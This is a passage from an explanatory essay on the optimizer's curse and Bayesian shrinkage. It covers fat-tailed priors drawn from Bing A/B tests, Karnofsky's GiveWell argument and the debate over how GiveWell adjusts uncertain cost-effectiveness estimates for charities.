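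A later essay, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, objects to choosing a thin-tailed prior on the grounds that it prevents reckless decisions. It argues that beliefs should come first and decisions should follow from them. The essay grants that Karnofsky avoids this mistake by deriving the prior from life experience. But ordinary experience is mostly evidence about the middle of the distribution, and the argument depends on the tail.

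Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, treats the victim's own estimate of the probability that a mugger is honest as the noisy estimate. Pascal meets two equally common kinds of mugger, one honest with probability 10^(−16) and the other with probability 10^(−20). He cannot tell them apart, so his corrected probability is the average, about 5 × 10^(−17), whatever his initial estimate. Each mugger asks Pascal for his initial estimate and offers a reward that makes the deal look worth 1.5 times his wallet. If his estimate is 10^(−16), the deal is really worth 0.75 wallets and he should refuse. If it is 10^(−20), the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the deal is really worth about 7,500 wallets.

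Pascal should thus trust the mugger who seems less honest, which he finds bizarre. This result follows from ordinary shrinkage, which raises surprisingly low estimates and lowers surprisingly high ones. The correction also does not protect him from larger offers. The discount for any given estimate is finite, so a large enough reward outweighs it. Karnofsky's discount has no such limit because his error grows with the size of the claim, whereas Pascal's error about the mugger's honesty does not depend on the reward.

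### How heavy real tails are

Some of the best evidence on tails comes from online experiments. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues analysed tests of changes to Microsoft's Bing search engine. The preliminary version, *A/B Testing* (2018), covers 1,466 experiments averaging 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of queries on which users found what they wanted. The measured changes in this share had a standard deviation of 0.063%, yet half lay within a range only 0.036% wide, and the largest was 1.525%, or 24 standard deviations.

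Azevedo and colleagues fitted a t-shaped prior and estimated a tail index of 1.15 for this measure. Their estimates for three other short-run measures ranged from 0.84 to 1.32. Their estimates for two measures of long-run engagement were about 4, though noise obscures most of the signal in those measures. The same set of experiments can have a heavy tail on one measure and a much thinner one on another. According to the newsletter essay *The inequality of A/B testing*, the later paper attributes 74.8% of the historical gains to the top 2% of ideas.

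*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), an overview by four of the same researchers, illustrates how fat tails affect shrinkage, using a tail index of 1.31 and a standard error of 0.0224%. A measured gain of 0.054% shrinks to 0.01%, about a fifth of its size, while one of 0.081% shrinks only to 0.05%, more than 60% of its size. A normal prior matched to the mean and variance of the Bing data would give 0.021% and 0.031%, overestimating the smaller gain by a factor of about two and underestimating the larger by more than a third.

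These figures assume normal errors. With millions of users, this is reasonable for sampling error but not for engineering faults, which Azevedo and colleagues say are common and can produce outliers that look like a heavy tail. They removed every experiment that showed signs of trouble. If the shape of the error distribution were unknown, one estimate per idea would not be enough to tell whether the heavy tail came from the true effects or from the errors, and the posterior mean of an outlier depends on which it is. Repeating the most extreme experiments would help to distinguish the two.

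A flexible prior fitted to a small sample has a related weakness. *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) fits such a prior to 61 experiments. Each of the four largest results gets its own point in the prior and hardly shrinks, while the next two shrink so much that their ranks change. The prior leaves the four outliers almost unchanged largely because it was fitted to data that included them.

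Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating from Bing to anti-poverty programs, where the shape of the tail is in dispute. The economist Robin Hanson used effect sizes that Eva Vivalt had collected to argue that charity impacts are roughly normally distributed, which would mean that the best charity is not much better than a decent one. But a standardized effect size does not measure how much the outcome matters or what it cost. The blog post *Effectiveness* adds that normally distributed effect sizes are consistent with log-normally distributed cost-effectiveness, because cost-effectiveness is the product of many such factors.

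Ord doubts that a log-normal curve fits the extremes. The curve allows only positive values, but some health programs do harm. Others save almost as much money as they cost, so their benefit per net dollar has no upper limit. If net costs near zero are no rarer than slightly higher ones, that ratio has a tail index of 1. This tail comes from dividing by a small number, so a program can have a very high ratio without doing much good.

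The spread of a log-normal prior also matters a lot. David Barry, a commenter on GiveWell's 2011 post, supposed that a cost of $100 per life saved puts a charity in the top 5%. The typical charity then spends about $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude, but only about $260 if they span one.

More data of the ordinary kind would not settle the dispute, because a log-normal distribution and a power law differ clearly only among values so rare that few samples contain them. A log-normal with a spread of a factor of ten falls off near its top 2% like a power law with an index of about 1.0, and near its top 0.1% like one with an index of 1.4.

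The standard error of a tail index estimated from k extreme values is roughly the index divided by the square root of k. Distinguishing an index of 1.2 from 1 by two standard errors requires about 144 extreme values, or 7,200 options if only the top 2% belong to the tail. Selection makes the index even harder to estimate, because the largest estimates are also the most likely to contain large errors. An evaluator with 30 programs has far too few. If one program in 1,000 is exceptional, there is a 97% chance that her sample contains none, and her records will then look the same as if no such program existed.

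## Correcting estimates when outcome data are scarce

Charity evaluators rarely find out how much good a program did, so they have few true values from which to estimate a prior, but they still have to choose programs. In a 2011 GiveWell post, Holden Karnofsky argued that rough estimates need a Bayesian adjustment, but that evaluators can rarely use an explicit formula to make it.

Karnofsky started with a case in which a formula works well. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews, scored each beer as

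score = v/(v + m) × R + m/(v + m) × C.

Here R is the beer's average review, v is its number of reviews, and C is the average for all beers, which was 3.66. The site had set m to 10, which is equivalent to adding ten reviews of 3.66 to every beer. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

The choice of m can change the ranking. With m = 10, a beer with 20 reviews averaging 4.8 scores 4.42 and ranks below one with 500 reviews averaging 4.5, which scores 4.48. With m = 5, the first beer ranks higher, at 4.57 to 4.49. Karnofsky found it unclear how anyone would justify 10 over 1 or 100. But the formula is ordinary shrinkage with α = v/(v + m), and if reviews and true quality are normally distributed, the right m is the variance among reviews of one beer divided by the variance of true quality between beers. BeerAdvocate could estimate both variances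 from its millions of reviews.

A charity has no reviews to count, and its evaluator must also choose which average to shrink the estimate toward. For a deworming charity, which treats children for parasitic worms, Karnofsky suggested the average for deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, but nobody had figures for any of these.

He believed his intuition drew on far more reference classes than he could name, so a formal prior would leave out most of what he knew and be less accurate. He preferred to state the intuition openly and let others criticize it. He admitted that gut feeling can be an excuse for believing what one wants, and that outsiders can check a formula more easily than an intuition.

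Karnofsky also rejected two shortcuts. One is to claim almost no prior and take rough estimates nearly literally, although everyone has some experience of what their actions achieve. The other is to multiply every estimate by a cautious-looking figure such as 10%, which discounts noisy and reliable estimates equally.

One of his own rules of thumb was to trust conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. For the charity evaluator from the earlier sections, a single speculative estimate of 250 shrinks to 50, but the average of four such estimates shrinks from 250 to 125 if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average shrinks to 57, only slightly more than the corrected value for a single estimate.

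Several readers thought Karnofsky had confused the goal of maximizing expected value with a bad way of calculating it. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the post, replied that Karnofsky's objection was practical. The goal may be right, he said, but explicit calculations usually mislead because they are too hard to do well.

Toby Ord replied for Giving What We Can, a group that also recommended charities. He wrote that its members already shrank estimates informally but quoted the raw figures because they had not computed any others, and because people dislike numbers that depend on someone's subjective prior. Karnofsky was not convinced, because the group's recommendations seemed to follow the raw ranking. His own method also relies on informal adjustment, and an outsider cannot tell how large such an adjustment was or whether the evaluator made one.

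### Errors in the correction

Luke Muehlhauser was more optimistic, calling the solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Several commenters asked where the prior would come from, and one suspected that it would come from the same process as the estimates. This would weaken the correction. If an evaluator sees a speculative estimate of 250 and raises her prior mean from 0 to 100 because of it, the corrected value is 130 instead of 50. She can avoid this by writing down the prior before she sees the estimate.

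Another commenter pointed out that the corrected values are themselves estimates, and asked whether the chooser would "face the same problem all over again". She would not if the corrected values are correct posterior means, as the proof in the first section shows. But if she makes mistakes in the prior or the error model, choosing the highest corrected value favors options whose values those mistakes inflate.

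Suppose ten programs all have an estimate of 250 lives and an error spread of 100, so the right corrected value is 125 for each. The evaluator doesn't know the error spreads, and for each program she is equally likely to guess 50 or 200. Her corrected value is then 200 or 50, which is right on average. But at least one program almost certainly gets 200, and she picks it. Her expected disappointment is about 75 lives. It would have been 125 without any correction, so even this poor correction helps.

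If she had made the same wrong guess for all ten programs, choosing among them would have added no disappointment, just as it would have added none if all ten estimates had been off by the same amount. This is a reason to apply one simple rule to every program instead of judging each separately, although a simple rule misses real differences in reliability.

### Whether ignorance can supply a prior

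Chris Smith, who had been the lead researcher on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, rejected the Bayesian remedy in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The title uses the writer David Chapman's term for a simple solution to a hard problem that depends on something people usually lack. Smith accepted that shrinkage may work very well for an organization with many past estimates and precisely measured results. Most philanthropy has neither, and some causes are too new for anyone to have collected such data.

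Some people choose a prior by treating all possibilities as equally likely. Chris Smith objected that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution", and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose an evaluator knows only that saving a life costs between $100 and $10,000. If she treats every cost in that range as equally likely, a million dollars saves 465 lives on average. The same range is equivalent to 100 to 10,000 lives per million dollars, and if she treats every number of lives as equally likely, the average is 5,050. The two prior means differ by a factor of 11, although she has the same information in both cases.

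Intuition can be just as unstable. Chris Smith first guessed that the chance of seeing a working digital copy of a human brain was 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. Smith also doubted that Karnofsky's intuitions were really priors. Anyone who can describe a prior can calculate with it, even if it is poorly justified, so someone who says the calculation is rarely possible may not have a prior. Karnofsky's method would then be ordinary critical thinking, and calling it Bayesian would make it sound more rigorous than it is.

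Chris Smith offered no replacement formula, but recommended favouring programs that look good under several models, asking experts who think differently, and funding work whose results donors can observe.

Defenders of the remedy replied that all of this advice also follows from ordinary probability, and that giving up probabilities does not improve the choice. An evaluator who refuses to state a prior still has to choose between programs with strong and weak evidence, and her choices imply how much weight she gives each estimate. Suppose she prefers a careful program with a corrected value of 120 to a speculative one with an estimate of 400. If her prior mean is zero, she gives the speculative estimate a weight below 0.30. If she also prefers another speculative program, with an estimate of 300, to a careful one with a corrected value of 105, she gives that estimate a weight above 0.35.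 Unless the second speculative program has better evidence than the first, these choices conflict, and she would probably not notice without calculating the weights.

This reply shows that probabilities are useful for checking consistency, but not that any particular prior is right. Several priors may still look equally reasonable and favour different programs, as Chris Smith points out.

An evaluator can often avoid choosing a single prior by calculating where the ranking changes. Suppose a careful program has an estimate of 250 with an error spread of 50, and a speculative one has an estimate of 600 with an error spread of 200. With a normal prior centred on zero, the speculative program ranks higher only if the spread of true values across programs exceeds about 156. The evaluator then needs to decide only whether the spread is larger than that. If her plausible priors include spreads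 both above and below 156, her data do not settle the choice between the two programs.

The dispute matters most when comparing very different causes, where the estimates differ most in reliability. A comment under the forum version, *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, gives the example of AI safety research, whose value is far more uncertain than the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people.

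### Ranking by a low percentile

In *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* (2022), Noah Haber proposed a rule that requires no prior. GiveWell compares its best guess of a program's cost-effectiveness with a threshold, regardless of how uncertain that guess is. Haber argued that this favours uncertain programs and makes GiveWell risk-seeking in effect, even though it intends to be risk-neutral.

Haber would give each uncertain input a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the result thousands of times with new random values for the inputs. GiveWell would then rank programs by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th. In GiveWell's model of a campaign to distribute mosquito nets in Uganda, the best guess is that the campaign does 18 times as much good per dollar as giving money directly to poor households. The 25th percentile is 7 times, and the 20th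 can be no higher, so Haber's rule would rank the campaign at 7 times or less.

The rule is easy to announce in advance and treats every program alike, which limits case-by-case errors. But a percentile removes a fixed multiple of the error spread, while shrinkage removes more from higher estimates, so the two methods can choose different programs. In the earlier example with 15 careful and 15 speculative programs, if the simulation uses the uncorrected estimates, the 20th percentile averages 152 for the top careful program and 220 for the top speculative one. The rule would usually pick the speculative program, even though that program saves only half as many lives on average. Based on these averages, the careful program ranks higher only at about the 10th percentile or lower.

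The rule has the opposite fault if the inputs already include a sceptical adjustment. A program with a careful estimate of 250 and one with a speculative estimate of 1,000 both have a posterior mean of 200, so a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible on average should be indifferent between them. But their 20th percentiles after the adjustment are 162 and 125, so the rule penalizes the speculative program a second time.

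In *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, another contest entry, co-author Tanae Rao tried explicit shrinkage instead. Rao assumed a normal prior with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.005 GiveWell units of value per dollar, where one unit is roughly the good done by doubling one person's consumption for a year. With this prior, New Incentives, which pays families in Nigeria to vaccinate their children, fell from second to fourth among GiveWell's top charities.

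Rao called the method rough and no longer endorses every argument in the post, but the exercise showed that modelling only part of the uncertainty is risky. With an eighth of the full error spread, the ranking did not change. With a quarter, New Incentives fell to third, and with half, to fourth. The risk is greater if the omitted part differs between programs. A trial in another city may have a narrow confidence interval, but no published interval covers the doubt about whether its results carry over. An evaluator who simulates only published intervals would penalize a program with a noisier but more relevant trial.

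### Adjusting each input

In GiveWell's first response, in December 2022, Isabel Arjmand wrote that GiveWell made "ad hoc adjustments for uncertainty" and had no rule for penalizing more uncertain programs. Arjmand worried that full simulation would make the models harder for outsiders to follow and harder to compare.

A year later, GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* gave a fuller defence. GiveWell's models mostly multiply the size of a problem by the effect of a program and divide by the program's cost. Researchers adjust each input before entering it, using other data, expert opinion and common sense. GiveWell therefore regards most inputs as posterior beliefs already, and rejects a further penalty on the total because it would over-correct.

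The largest adjustment is for deworming. A trial found that treating children raised their adult income by 10% per year, but nobody has replicated the result, and the trial's effects on schooling seem too small to explain it. GiveWell multiplies the effect by 0.13, which leaves 1.3%. For vitamin A supplements the multiplier is 0.74, and for preventive malaria medicine GiveWell makes little or no adjustment to the trial results.

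The researchers choose these multipliers without a formal prior, but readers can work out the assumptions they imply. If the prior and the errors are both normal and the prior mean is zero, a multiplier of 0.13 implies that the standard deviation of the errors is 2.6 times that of the plausible true effects. A multiplier of 0.74 implies a ratio of 0.6. Critics can then dispute these ratios, although the multipliers also adjust for suspected bias, which shrinkage alone does not correct.

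A reader's comment under the forum version of *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* raises a problem with fixed multipliers. If the deworming trial had found a 20% gain, the corrected effect would double to 2.6%, although the result would be even harder to believe. Doubling is right if errors are normally distributed, but not if large errors are fairly common. GiveWell would have to reset the multiplier for each new result.

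GiveWell also uses cruder tools. Fifteen trials suggest that safe water reduces deaths among young children by 30% on average, according to *GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog. GiveWell considers effects this large implausible, so it applies a "plausibility cap". A cap leaves every estimate below it unchanged, however noisy. In the running example, a cap of 150 would cut a careful estimate of 250 to 150, when it should be 200, and leave a speculative estimate of 140 unchanged, when it should be 28.

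GiveWell gives practical reasons for adjusting inputs instead of totals. Its researchers have some sense of how much a deworming pill could plausibly raise someone's income, but much less of how cost-effective a whole program should be. Adjusting the inputs also lets readers see what GiveWell believes about each step. If GiveWell did adjust the total, it would first remove the adjustments to the inputs, then shrink each result toward a prior for that program. It would prefer this to using a fixed percentile, which might not match anyone's beliefs.

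Researchers can forget to apply shrinkage, and GiveWell found two places where its own had. Insecticide-treated nets work less well where mosquitoes have become resistant, so GiveWell lowered its estimates of the nets' effect. It based each country's adjustment on the average of its resistance tests, though results within many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. The adjustment was 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, a difference GiveWell now thinks is mostly noise. These adjustments make nets appear 2.1 times as effective in Nigeria as in Chad. Shrinking both halfway to their average would reduce the ratio to 1.4. GiveWell says it may have sent too little money to Chad because it did not shrink the adjustments.

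The second case was the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. In GiveWell's figures, rotavirus caused 36% of young children's diarrhoea deaths in the Nigerian state of Bauchi but only 2% in the Indian state of Bihar. Yet a trial in India had found that the vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%. GiveWell warned that dividing data by age, region and disease makes it easier to select on noise.

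GiveWell admits that it cannot tell whether its adjustments make its estimates more accurate, or whether Haber's rule would do better, because it seldom observes the true values. It promised to publish ranges for key inputs and, for some programs, for overall cost-effectiveness. It later said that it had fallen behind on the overall ranges but still planned to add them. It also repeated that it would not base decisions on these ranges and that it still preferred using sceptical inputs to adjusting the overall estimate.

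### Selection among adjusted programs

A more recent objection is that GiveWell adjusts each program in isolation and makes no correction for then choosing among them. The objection fails if GiveWell's inputs are what it says they are. If each input is the true posterior mean given all the evidence, and the inputs to a program are independent, their product is the program's posterior mean, and choosing the highest needs no further correction. (Because cost is a divisor, the relevant input is the average number of people reached per dollar, which is higher than one divided by the average cost.)

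If the inputs are correlated, multiplying their means gives the wrong estimate even when each mean is correct. Suppose two inputs each have a standard deviation of half their mean and a correlation of 0.5. The mean of their product is then 12.5% higher than the product of their means. With a correlation of −0.5 it is 12.5% lower, so programs with negatively correlated inputs would look better than they are.

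A larger problem is that the inputs are judgements. Suppose GiveWell compares ten equally good programs, each with three inputs that are right on average but typically off by about 20%. Multiplying the inputs compounds their errors, and the program that looks best will appear about 1.6 times as good as it is. The problem is worst when the programs are equally good, but it arises to some degree whenever errors in the adjustments differ between programs, as they probably did for Chad and Nigeria.

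A percentile rule would not correct this reliably, because a simulation includes only the uncertainty that researchers recognize. But an evaluator can measure some of the error without outcome data by having two analysts adjust the same programs independently. Half the variance of the differences between their totals estimates the variance of one analyst's individual errors. The evaluator can then shrink the totals to allow for that variance alone, to avoid penalizing the rest of the uncertainty twice.

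The two analysts may still share a mistake, such as trusting the same flawed trial, and comparing their totals would not reveal it. GiveWell hopes to learn more about its errors from follow-up data and from reviews of past grants.
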